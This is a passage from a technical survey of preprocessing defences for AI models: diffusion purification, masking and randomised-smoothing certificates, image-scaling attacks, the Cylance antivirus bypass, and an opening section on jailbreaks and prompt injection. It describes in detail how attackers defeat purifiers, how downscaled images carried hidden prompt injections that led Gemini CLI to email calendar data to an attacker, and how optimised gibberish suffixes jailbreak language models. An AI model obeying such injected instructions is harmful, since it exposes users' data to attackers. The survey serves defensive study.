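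Kassis and colleagues attacked the defense using repeated draws and corrected gradients. Counting one wrong label in ten draws as a failure, the defense held on only 17.19% of 256 CIFAR-10 images. A comparable attack run with Wang and colleagues' code had given 36.91% under the same rule, so much of the difference probably comes from the gradients.

One remedy is to take a majority vote over several purified copies. If p, the chance that one copy fails, is 0.1, the chance that six or more of ten fail is about 1 in 7,000. But an attacker who expects a vote can search for an image that fools most copies, for example by averaging the gradient over many of them. DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy under a ten-copy vote. The vote is therefore worth having, though it multiplies the computation by ten.

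Kassis and colleagues then defeated the vote with an attack that learns filters to change neighbouring pixels together, producing smooth variations instead of speckle. The attack limits a measure of visible difference but sets no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. DiffPure's robust accuracy under a vote fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. Smooth changes survive purification, as the cat does, because they extend over many pixels and the random noise averages out.

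### A shopping agent and a dishonest seller

The tests so far used classifiers and small pictures of a fixed size. An AI agent on the web works from screenshots, and its decision may depend on one photograph or a few words in them. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that takes both images and text.

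The agent saw a web-shop page of 960 × 540 pixels with five product cards and had to choose the product named in the search box. Each card showed a photograph with a product number, price and rating. The attacker controlled the photograph on one wrong card and wanted the agent to choose that card. Because the model is public, the attacker could prepare the photograph using a private copy of the model. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255 of its full range, which is enough for a person to see the alteration, but two annotators could still recognise the products.

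For the grey-box test, Lin and colleagues prepared eight altered versions of the photograph for each page and scored each defence on the version that was most effective against it. Three of the eight had to still work after random JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur, which a picture uploaded to a real shop might undergo. Without a defence, at least one version worked on 43 of 60 pages.

Their main purifier, DC-4, is a faster version of Divide-and-Conquer, a 2025 method that adds more noise to the areas the model attends to than to the rest. DC-4 runs the diffusion network four times instead of 200. It processes the page in overlapping tiles to keep its full resolution. The agent scores four purified copies and bases its decision on the average. The table gives the results for 200 clean pages and 60 attacked ones, with 95% intervals.

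| Defence | Clean cost, in points | Accuracy, grey-box attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG-60 (JPEG at quality 60) | 3.0 [1.0, 5.5] | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3% [1.7, 16.7] |
| Random noise, not removed afterwards | 3.4 [0.3, 6.8] | 39.6% [28.3, 51.3] | 12.1% [5.0, 20.0] |
| Diffusion purifier, noise level 0.2 everywhere | 4.0 [1.0, 7.5] | 85.0% [75.0, 93.3] | 50.8% [38.3, 63.3] |
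| DC-4 | 3.0 [−0.3, 6.5] | 87.5% [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5% [45.0, 70.0] |
| DC-4+ (more noise outside the attended areas) | 5.3 [1.5, 9.3] | 89.2% [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8% [70.8, 90.0] |

DC-4 and JPEG-60 reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount, but DC-4 kept more than twice the accuracy against the grey-box attacker. The difference held up on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and on 273 further pages with previously unused products, where DC-4 kept 83.2% and the best low-compute transformation with a similar loss on clean pages kept 44.0%. DC-4's advantage over compression is therefore well supported for this kind of page.

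The protection comes mostly from the amount of noise. When Lin and colleagues applied one noise level to the whole page, grey-box accuracy was 51.7% at level 0.1, 85.0% at 0.2, 88.3% at 0.3 and 81.7% at 0.4. Over the same range, the loss of accuracy on clean images rose from 1.0 to 15.5 points. Adding extra noise to the attended areas made no clear difference. SSNI, a purifier that estimates the right amount of noise for each image, reached 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed level that lost the same accuracy on clean images. Its estimates barely rose on photographs with smooth alterations, which it failed to distinguish from ordinary content. Another purifier, DiffCAP, reached only 30.0%, so an operator cannot assume that every diffusion purifier will outperform JPEG.

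The page design probably made the attack easier. The cards had no product names, and when Lin and colleagues blanked out the photograph of the correct product, the agent did no better than chance. In most real shops the agent could also read a title, so the attacker would have to make the title match the altered photograph or fool the agent despite the mismatch.

### Why the adaptive figures can only fall

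A successful attack proves that the defence fails on that page, but a failed attack does not prove that it works there, because a longer or better-designed search might have succeeded. Apart from sampling error, 57.5% is therefore an upper bound on DC-4's robust accuracy on these pages. DiffPure's original 70.64% was also an upper bound.

Lin and colleagues avoided several of the earlier mistakes. They calculated the gradient through every run of the diffusion network, included a smooth alteration among the attacks, and scored the results on fresh random draws. As a check, they extended the attack on 20 pages from 60 steps to 180 and added a restart. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for DC-4 and by 15 points for the purifier with a fixed noise level of 0.2. But DC-4 started this check at 97.5%, far above its 57.5% in the main test, so its small drop is only weak reassurance.

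They did not report the same check for DC-4+, which has the most impressive adaptive result in the table. Its extra noise may remove more of the attack, but it may also make the gradient more erratic, and the attack averaged only two random draws per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to 128. The 80.8% figure is promising but not reliable until someone runs a longer attack with more draws.

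Whether the grey-box or the adaptive figure matters more depends on what a seller can learn about the agent's preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues identified common preprocessors in around 50 queries, and a seller with access to the same shopping agent could try something similar, although random draws would make the agent's answers less consistent. Unlike an attacker at a login, the seller does not have to resubmit the image, because the altered photograph stays on the page and every visiting agent purifies it again with new random draws. A seller who wants extra sales gains in proportion to the defence's average failure rate, but an attacker who wants a single unauthorised payment may need only one success.

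Newer purifiers need the same scrutiny. *TARO* (2026) proposes another way of using diffusion models as purifiers, and *NADD* (2026) proposes amplifying the noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that related defences share weaknesses, so that breaking one exposes the others. A high score on AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for comparing defences, would not be enough to show that a new purifier is robust. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy against AutoAttack but only 46.84% against a simpler attack that averaged over random draws.

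MimicDiffusion shows how large the error can be. This purifier generates a new image from pure noise, using the input only as a guide, and its developers reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. According to Kassis and colleagues, the developers' code had omitted the gradient through the guide, which was the only route from the input to the output. With the gradient restored, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% when repeated draws were put to a vote, and to 2.73% when a single failed draw counted as a failure.

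### Small text and waiting time

A diffusion model usually works at a fixed size, often 256 × 256 pixels, and earlier purifiers shrank every input to fit. Shrinking can make a street sign or a label unreadable, though it matters little for a photograph of a cat. Lin and colleagues measured the effect on 250 questions from TextVQA, a collection of photographs with questions about the text in them. Purifying a shrunken copy lowered accuracy by 35.7 points [29.5, 42.0], while using DC-4 at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points [0.5, 7.6].

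The smaller drop required a majority vote over 20 purified copies. When the researchers averaged the scores of four copies instead, DC-4 lowered performance by 10.8 points [6.9, 14.9]. The diffusion model redraws small letters a little differently each time, and a single copy may contain a plausible but wrong character.

Purification also helped on these photographs when the alteration was too faint to notice. On 126 of them, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy under a grey-box attack was 22.8% without a defence and 87.6% with DC-4. With JPEG compression at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% against attacks that allowed for qualities between 60 and 95. It fell to 57.1% when Lin and colleagues added one attack that allowed for qualities down to 10. An attacker can weaken the JPEG defence without knowing its exact setting by preparing for a wide enough range.

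On an NVIDIA H100 data-centre processor, DC-4 took 1.05 seconds to produce one purified copy of a web-shop page, and the 200-step version took 45.57 seconds. Four DC-4 copies made one after another would take about 4 seconds. A text-heavy photograph took DC-4 1.41 seconds per copy, so the 20 copies used for the 4.0-point figure would take about 28 seconds. Such delays may be acceptable for an agent that places an occasional order, but hardly for one that reads hundreds of pages in a session.

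## Masking and noise methods that come with a proof

Testing a defence with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, such as DC-4's 57.5%. A certified defence gives a lower bound that holds even if the attacker knows the whole system. Two preprocessing methods provide such a bound for an existing classifier. PatchCleanser masks parts of the image and is designed to counter an attacker who can change one small region at will. Randomised smoothing adds noise to copies of the image and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. It is designed to counter faint changes spread over the whole image.

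### Hiding a patch without knowing where it is

An adversarial patch attack changes a small part of a picture, for example by putting a printed sticker on an object. Its perturbation budget limits the area that the attacker may change but not how much each pixel changes. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) relies on the fact that a classifier can usually still recognise a dog when a blank rectangle, or mask, hides part of the picture. If the mask hides the whole sticker, the classifier receives none of the pixels that the attacker changed.

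The defender doesn't know where the sticker is, and trying every position is slow, since a mask of 24 × 24 pixels fits into a 224 × 224 image in about 40,000 ways. Xiang and colleagues therefore use a few larger masks that overlap. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the previous one, the masks must have a width of at least

m = p + s − 1

A mask of this width covers every patch that starts within its first s pixels, and the next mask covers a patch that starts later.

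For example, a square patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 image is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions along each side, the spacing s is 33 pixels and the mask width m is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, both across and down, giving 36 masks that each hide about 8% of the image. At least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

A simple vote among the 36 masked copies would fail, because usually only one mask hides the patch completely and the attacker may control the labels of the other 35 copies. PatchCleanser finds the right copy with a second round of masking:

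1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one. Add each of the 36 masks to it in turn and classify the results.
3. If all the second-round labels for one of these copies match its first-round label, return that label.
4. If no copy passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

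Suppose a sticker on a photograph of a dog makes a classifier label most masked copies "cat". The copy whose mask hides the sticker is labelled "dog", and keeps that label under any second mask. Another copy, with the sticker visible, might be labelled "fox". That copy fails the test because one of the second masks hides the sticker and changes the label to "dog".

### Why checking pairs of masks is enough

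To certify an image, Xiang and colleagues apply every possible pair of 36 masks to the clean version. A pair may use the same mask twice, so there are 36 images with one mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two different masks. If the classifier labels all 666 correctly, PatchCleanser returns the correct label when any patch of the assumed size is added to the image. They prove this by checking each of the three places where the procedure can return a label.

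- **Step 1.** One of the masks hides the whole patch. That copy is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so its label is correct. If all the labels agree, they are therefore all correct.
- **Step 3.** Suppose a copy has a wrong label. One of the second masks hides the patch, which leaves a clean image with two masks, and its label is correct. The second-round labels therefore don't all match the wrong label, and the copy fails.
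- **Step 4.** Suppose the most common label is wrong. The copy with the patch hidden then has a different, correct label, so it goes through the second round. Every image in its second round is a clean image with two masks, so all the labels are correct and step 3 returns the right answer. The procedure never reaches step 4.

The argument does not depend on what the patch looks like or on what the attacker knows, so there is no need to test adaptive attacks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an image that fails it may still withstand every patch, though without a proof.

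### What the masks protect, and at what cost

On ImageNet, with a vision transformer (a common type of image classifier) and a square patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified robust accuracy of 62.1%. The same classifier had a clean accuracy of 84.8% without the defence, so PatchCleanser lowered it by less than one percentage point. The best earlier certified defence had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified robust accuracy of 26.0%. PatchCleanser classified about 22% of the test images correctly when they were clean but could not certify them.

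By default, Xiang and colleagues also trained their classifiers on images with two blank squares in random places. They call this step optional, but an operator who cannot retrain will probably get certified accuracy below 62.1%.

The proof also requires an upper limit on the size of the patch. If the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, the masks may not be able to hide it, and the guarantee no longer holds. Assuming a larger patch barely affects clean accuracy, but fewer images can be certified. Certified accuracy was 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 × 112, which covers a quarter of the image.

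Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. On 500 images, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image and 49.8% against any rectangle of up to that area. It was 63.2% against a single 2% square and 45.8% against two separate 1% squares. For two patches, the defense replaces each mask with a pair, and the certificate requires the model to label the image correctly with four masks on it at once.

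A clean image usually needs only the 36 first-round classifications, while an attacked one may need all 666. Processing averaged 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. An operator with a person on call could settle for detecting patches. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that only raises an alarm, reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy in Xiang and colleagues' tests. However, an attacker can set off the alarm every time.

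*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's two-round method to images with several labels, and still treated PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for single-label images. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims up to 13.4% higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser with a single round. It places the masks so that exactly k of them cover any possible patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the system returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

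This voting rule seems to leave a gap. Suppose the model labels the k copies with the patch hidden as "dog", and the attacker designs the patch so that the model labels one other copy "dog" and the rest "cat". "Dog" appears k + 1 times, so the system returns "cat". Correct labels on the masked clean images do not rule this out, so the guarantee needs a further condition. Operators should wait for an independent check of the proof before relying on the higher figure. The time saving is also smaller than it looks, because Xiang and colleagues had already described a variant of PatchCleanser whose worst-case computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks. That variant has the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy.

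### A vote among noisy copies

Masks are useless against faint noise over the whole image, because no mask covers it. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with its own random noise, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no alteration smaller than

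R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winning label. Size is the root of the summed squared pixel changes, as in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who alters the image moves the cloud without changing its shape. Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that gives the winning label to 90% of the original cloud, and worked out which would lose the most from such a move. This worst-case classifier has a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the move and 0.64 from the centre of the cloud. If the attacker moves the cloud by 0.3, the winning label still gets about 75% of the copies. At 0.64 the centre reaches the boundary and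 the share falls to 50%. Every other classifier that starts at 90% does at least as well, so the winning label keeps its majority for any move shorter than 0.64.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower bound, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. A system that needs only the label can use 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds, but it then gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make this happen more often with an alteration just inside the certified radius.

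### Why an ordinary classifier needs a denoiser

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. An ordinary classifier saw hardly any heavy noise in training and mislabels most noisy copies, so p is too low to certify much. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) certified only 4% of images at that radius with an unmodified ResNet-50, and 33% with a denoising network in front of it.

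They trained the denoiser so that the classifier would give a cleaned-up copy the same label as the original photograph. They still certified 31% of images when they treated the classifier as a black box and trained the denoiser on substitute models. They also put denoisers in front of commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, which increased the number of images they could certify. The test was small, with 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each, but it shows that a customer can add a certified defence to a model that only the vendor can change.

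The denoiser has an easier task than a purifier such as DiffPure because it has to remove only the noise that the defender added. The proof does not require it to remove the attacker's alteration. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, including a denoiser and a classifier joined together. Accurate gradients through the denoiser therefore cannot help an attacker change the winning label inside the certified radius, although such gradients greatly weakened DiffPure.

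Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined an existing diffusion model, used as the denoiser, with an existing classifier that had 88.6% accuracy, without training either. They ran the diffusion network only once per noisy copy, because the usual series of small steps added false details that misled the classifier. The table gives their results on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

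| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

An operator has to choose one row in advance, but the paper's headline figures take the best row for each radius, so no single system achieves all of them. The zeros appear because the number of copies is limited to 10,000. Even if all of them get the same label, the lower bound on p stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ.

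Much of the improvement over Salman and colleagues' 33% probably comes from the stronger classifier. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% at radius 0.5 with a vision transformer and 55.7% with a weaker network behind the same denoiser. On ImageNet, classifiers trained specially for smoothing still did slightly better than their method at radii of 1.5 and 2.0, and much better at 3.0, where the best reached 23.4%.

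*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) goes back to training the classifier, so that it can cope with the denoiser's errors, and reports the best certified accuracy so far on ImageNet for this kind of alteration. An operator who cannot change the model can't use that improvement. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) instead changes how the diffusion model removes the noise. One version had the best clean accuracy in a comparison on 250 ImageNet images at high noise levels.

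Computing time is a serious obstacle. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 data-centre processor, working on 32 images at once. If each noisy copy takes 1.5 seconds, certifying one photograph with 10,000 copies takes about four hours. If the figure is for the whole batch of 32, certification takes about eight minutes, and even a quick answer from 100 copies takes about six seconds.

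### How small the certified changes are

Cohen and colleagues point out that a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 on the usual scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8. But changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 makes a total change of size 12.2, which is 24 times the radius at which Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images and four times the largest radius in the table. Their figures therefore cannot be compared with robust accuracies for attacks that may change every value by up to 8/255.

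A sticker exceeds the limit by even more. Turning a black square of 32 × 32 pixels white is an alteration of size 55. An operator who expects both stickers and faint noise would need both defences, and neither proof covers an attacker who combines stickers with noise.

### Certifying an image after it arrives

Smoothing has a practical advantage over PatchCleanser in that the operator can rule out that a small enough attack changed the label, without seeing the original image. If the system certifies the label of an image with a radius of 0.64 and the attacker has altered that image by 0.5, the clean original lies within the radius and would have received the same label. The label may still be wrong, since a classifier that mistakes a clean image of a dog for a cat can get a certificate for "cat".

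PatchCleanser's certificate requires the clean image and its true label, which an operator doesn't have for a new image that may already contain a patch. The 62.1% is therefore an estimate from labelled test images of how often the defence will hold, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for any individual image in use. *MRCert* (October 2026) claims to be the first masking defence that can certify the recovered label of an image that already contains a patch. If the proof holds up, an operator could accept certified labels automatically and send the other images to a person.

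## Preprocessing as a source of attacks: image downscaling and file parsing

Preprocessing can also add a weakness that the model itself does not have. Nearly every system preprocesses its input, because a model accepts data only in a certain form. An image classifier needs pictures of a fixed size, so a program shrinks them. An antivirus model needs a list of measurements, so a program called a parser extracts them from each file. Engineers usually choose these steps for convenience, without considering attackers.

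### Reducing eight pixels to two

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined nine popular image models and found that every one had a fixed input size. NVIDIA's sample models for self-driving cars take images of 200 × 66 pixels, but the largest frames from the cameras NVIDIA recommended are 1928 × 1208, which is about 176 times as many pixels.

Suppose that a program has to shrink a row of eight pixels to two. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each group of four and ignores the other three. If it copies the first of each group, two different rows give these results, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

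200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 → 200, 200

0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200 → 0, 0

The second row is mostly light grey, but its small version is completely black. When the method shrinks a picture by a factor of four in both directions, it copies one pixel in 16. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the whole small picture while leaving 94% of the large one unchanged.

Many programs use bilinear scaling instead, which blends neighbouring pixels, but it can leave gaps too. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explain why. A scaling method slides a window along the row and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside it. The window moves by

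β = n / n′

pixels at a time, where n is the number of pixels before scaling and n′ the number after. If β is larger than the width of the window, some pixels never fall inside it. In their example, bilinear scaling reduces nine pixels to two, so β is 4.5, while the window is only 2 pixels wide. Three of the nine pixels determine the result. Even pixels inside the window count for little if they are near its edge.

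### A sheep that becomes a wolf

The attacker starts with two pictures, a source S for people to see and a target T for the model. The attack image A has to satisfy two conditions:

A ≈ S and scale(A) ≈ T

Xiao and colleagues wrote software that automatically searches for images whose content changes when they are shrunk. One image showed a sheep at full size. When a sample program for the Caffe machine-learning framework shrank it, the smaller image showed a wolf, which the program correctly classified as a white wolf.

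The attack worked on three scaling methods (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic) in each of the three frameworks the team examined. It also worked on commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. Baidu's service labelled a picture of another sheep "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The team did not know how these services shrank images, but most services use one of a few standard methods, so trying those was enough.

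The attack does not depend on the model, so retraining does not stop it. Even adversarial training does not help, because the network receives an ordinary picture of the wrong thing. The proofs behind PatchCleanser and randomised smoothing don't apply either, since they assume the attacker can change the model's input only by a limited amount, and this attacker can replace all of it.

The same trick can hide data poisoning. Quiring and colleagues point out that a backdoor trigger may appear in a training image only after the image is shrunk. A reviewer who checks the images at full size would then approve a dataset that contains the trigger.

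For some years, no one knew of any such attack outside the laboratory. When Quiring and colleagues' university announced their results, it quoted the team's leader, Konrad Rieck, as saying that nobody had reported a real case (TU Braunschweig, 2020).

### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

An attacker has more to gain when the model reads text in pictures, because a shrunken image can carry a prompt injection. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that look harmless at full size but contain legible instructions once a product has shrunk them, so the model receives text that the user never sees.

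The attack worked on Gemini CLI (Google's command-line assistant), Vertex AI Studio (a Google tool for developers), Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI product from another company. Trail of Bits first had to find out how each product shrank images, which it did by sending test patterns and examining the results. The firm also released a tool that generates attack images, so later attackers need less skill.

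The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI connected to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others. When a user uploaded an image, instructions hidden in it made the assistant email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Gemini CLI did not show the shrunken image or ask for confirmation. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size version, so even a user who checked the picture on the screen would not have seen the instructions. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the work is good evidence that the attack is possible in these products but not that it is reliable.

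Google did not accept that this was a security vulnerability in the default configuration, according to *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of press coverage by the investment-research service AllMind AI. Google argued that the attack succeeds only if users have overridden the default safety settings. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for Zapier's connector, which set Gemini CLI to trust the connector and approve its actions automatically. Both accounts can be true, since a default that comes with Zapier's connector may still override one of Google's. But Google's reply covers only what the assistant could do after it had received the instructions, and doesn't explain why a user should see one picture while the model receives another. Trail of Bits does not report any response from Genspark.

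### Removing the mismatch

One remedy is to average all the pixels in each group. In the example, the altered row would then give

(0 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 150

for both output pixels, which is a slightly darker grey instead of black. To make the small row black, the attacker would have to make all eight pixels black, and anyone looking at the large picture would see that. In general, lowering the average of a group by some amount means lowering its pixels by that amount on average. The attacker can no longer make a large change to the small picture with a few scattered pixels in the large one.

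Quiring and colleagues examined the scaling methods in three widely used imaging libraries and found that some already gave moderate protection. They also designed a defence for systems that have to keep a vulnerable method. Before scaling, it cleans the pixels that the method will use. In the example, it might replace each black pixel with a value typical of its neighbours, which would restore the 200. They report that in tests the defence stopped both attackers who did not know about it and adaptive attackers, while largely preserving image quality.

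One defence against image-scaling attacks is claimed to stop every possible variant. That would be hard to believe of a defence against adversarial examples, but it is more plausible here because scaling is a short, fixed formula. An analyst can work out how every pixel influences the result, which nobody can usefully do for a large neural network. The claim covers only the scaling step, so ordinary adversarial noise may still fool the model. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) considers the weaknesses of the scaling step and the model together.

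An operator could also reject suspicious images. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports that its detection methods reliably caught attacks that changed the entire downscaled image, even when the attacker adapted to them. Detection was also strong when an attack changed only a minor part of the image. The second result matters more for assistants, because a hidden instruction may take up only one corner of an image.

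Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable scaling method, since attacks are not limited to the three methods it studied. It recommends that products refuse images above a certain size instead of shrinking them. Users must then shrink larger images themselves, and can look at the result before uploading it. Shrinking loses some detail, which matters if the image contains small print. If a product must transform an image, Trail of Bits recommends that it show the user the version the model will receive.

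Such a preview has an advantage over averaging because, if taken just before the model, it shows the combined result of all the programs that may have shrunk the image. Each program may use a different method, and replacing one method leaves the others in place. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a later talk on the same work, extends the warning to other transformations, including some applied to audio.

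But a preview protects a system only if the user looks at it carefully. An agent that collects images from the web by itself needs a size limit or a safe scaling method. None of these measures stops instructions that are legible in the original image but overlooked by the user. Trail of Bits therefore considers the strongest defence to be a general one against prompt injection, in which text in an image cannot start a sensitive action without the user's confirmation.

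### Harmless text in a malicious file

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product then owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. A parser first extracted features, or measurable properties, from a file, and a mathematical model then turned them into a score (BlackBerry, 2019). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports about 7,000 features. Many depended on which strings, or pieces of text, the file contained.

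Skylight, an Australian security firm, found that adding strings from a popular video game to a malicious program pushed the score from Cylance's product strongly towards benign. The strings were never run, so they did not change what the program did. One modified hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most benign. Skylight suspected that Cylance's engineers had biased the model when they earlier adjusted the product to stop false alarms about the game, which would mean that a fix for false alarms had made malware easier to disguise.

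Skylight and BlackBerry disagreed about how widely the method worked. Skylight called it a universal bypass, meaning a simple treatment that works on almost any malicious program. It worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on 340 of the 384 files (88.54%) in a larger collection. BlackBerry replied that the bypass was not universal and affected one anti-malware component of the product in certain circumstances. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), published as note VU#489481, gives two success rates for the bypass: about 85% as reported by researchers and 50% in Cylance's internal tests.

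The gap is too large to be chance, since the sampling error for 384 files is only about 3 percentage points. The companies probably tested different files or modified them differently, but CERT/CC gives no details of Cylance's tests. "Universal" is too strong for a method that failed on 44 files. BlackBerry's reply also seems too reassuring, because Skylight ran some of the modified files on computers protected by Cylance and no other component blocked them. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

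### What BlackBerry changed

BlackBerry announced three changes, one to the parser and two to the model:

- The parser received controls that detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- Engineers strengthened the model to detect when certain features had too much weight in proportion to the others.
- They removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The parser change is a non-patch mitigation, while the changes to the model are a patch, though perhaps only a partial one. BlackBerry did not publish the effect of each change separately, so we cannot tell from this case how well the parser controls would have worked alone.

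Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019. Cylance dated its patch 21 July and told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the vulnerability. But on 7 September, Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to verify the fix in the business edition.

CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published strings and to make similar attacks harder to find. It also thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, rather than from a test of the patched product. CERT/CC knew of no public evidence about whether the structure of program files made such attacks harder.

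It advised customers to install the patch and to add other layers of detection, for example on the email server. Skylight's chief executive told TechTarget, in *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that he thought antivirus products from Symantec and Trend Micro did not rely on AI enough to be at risk. He suspected that some products that relied on it more could be vulnerable to a similar process.

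### Giving everyone the same input

The Cylance flaw lay partly in the parser, which passed on text that had no effect on the program's behaviour, and partly in the model, which gave that text far too much weight. The scaling attacks could work even if the model was sound. Both kinds of attack used a difference between two versions of the input. In the scaling attacks, the model received a different picture from the one a person had approved. In the Cylance attack, the model scored the program together with the added text, while the computer ran only the program.

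Both cases support the rule that the person, the automatic checker and the model should all judge the same input, the one that determines what happens next. For images, this means running checks after the last transformation. A filter that looks for written instructions should examine the downscaled image, and so should anyone who reviews training images. The rule also applies to phishing sites that use cloaking, which send different pages to the scanner and the victim.

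A parser for program files could ignore everything that the computer will not run, but it often cannot determine in advance what that is. Some legitimate programs, such as self-extracting archives, store data at the end of the file and read it when they start. Malware can do the same, so a parser that discarded all such data would give attackers a new place to hide malicious content.

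## Screening and marking text before it reaches a language model

Suppose an insurance company uses a language model to summarise claims and answer customers' emails. The model belongs to a vendor and the company cannot retrain it, but the company can process text before sending it to the model. It could filter out improbable text, rewrite the input, mark it as untrusted, or use a separately trained classifier to block suspicious inputs.

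The company has to defend against two kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user writes the hostile instructions, and the user is usually the victim.

### Why text is harder to clean than a photograph

Text has no harmless equivalent of JPEG compression. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses its meaning, and changing one digit of an account number sends the money to somebody else.

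Legitimate text may also contain instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars to an account can be harmless when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a document. A filter that examines only the words cannot tell the two apart. Removing every instruction would ruin manuals, recipes and most office email. Even without an attacker, a model may act on an instruction meant for a human reader.

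Attackers also have more freedom with text. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues note that people don't check what goes into a language model, so an attacker gains little by keeping changes small. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change, since automated attacks on text then took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Text is harder to attack automatically because an attacker has to replace one word with another, whereas a pixel value can be adjusted slightly along a gradient.

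### Filtering and rewriting in 2023

Jain and colleagues tested simple defences against one jailbreak, published earlier that year. An optimiser adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a forbidden request and adjusts them until the model complies. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.) The suffix usually looks like gibberish, which suggests filtering by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is:

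log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability a language model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1/20, and 5,000 if each has a probability of 1/5,000.

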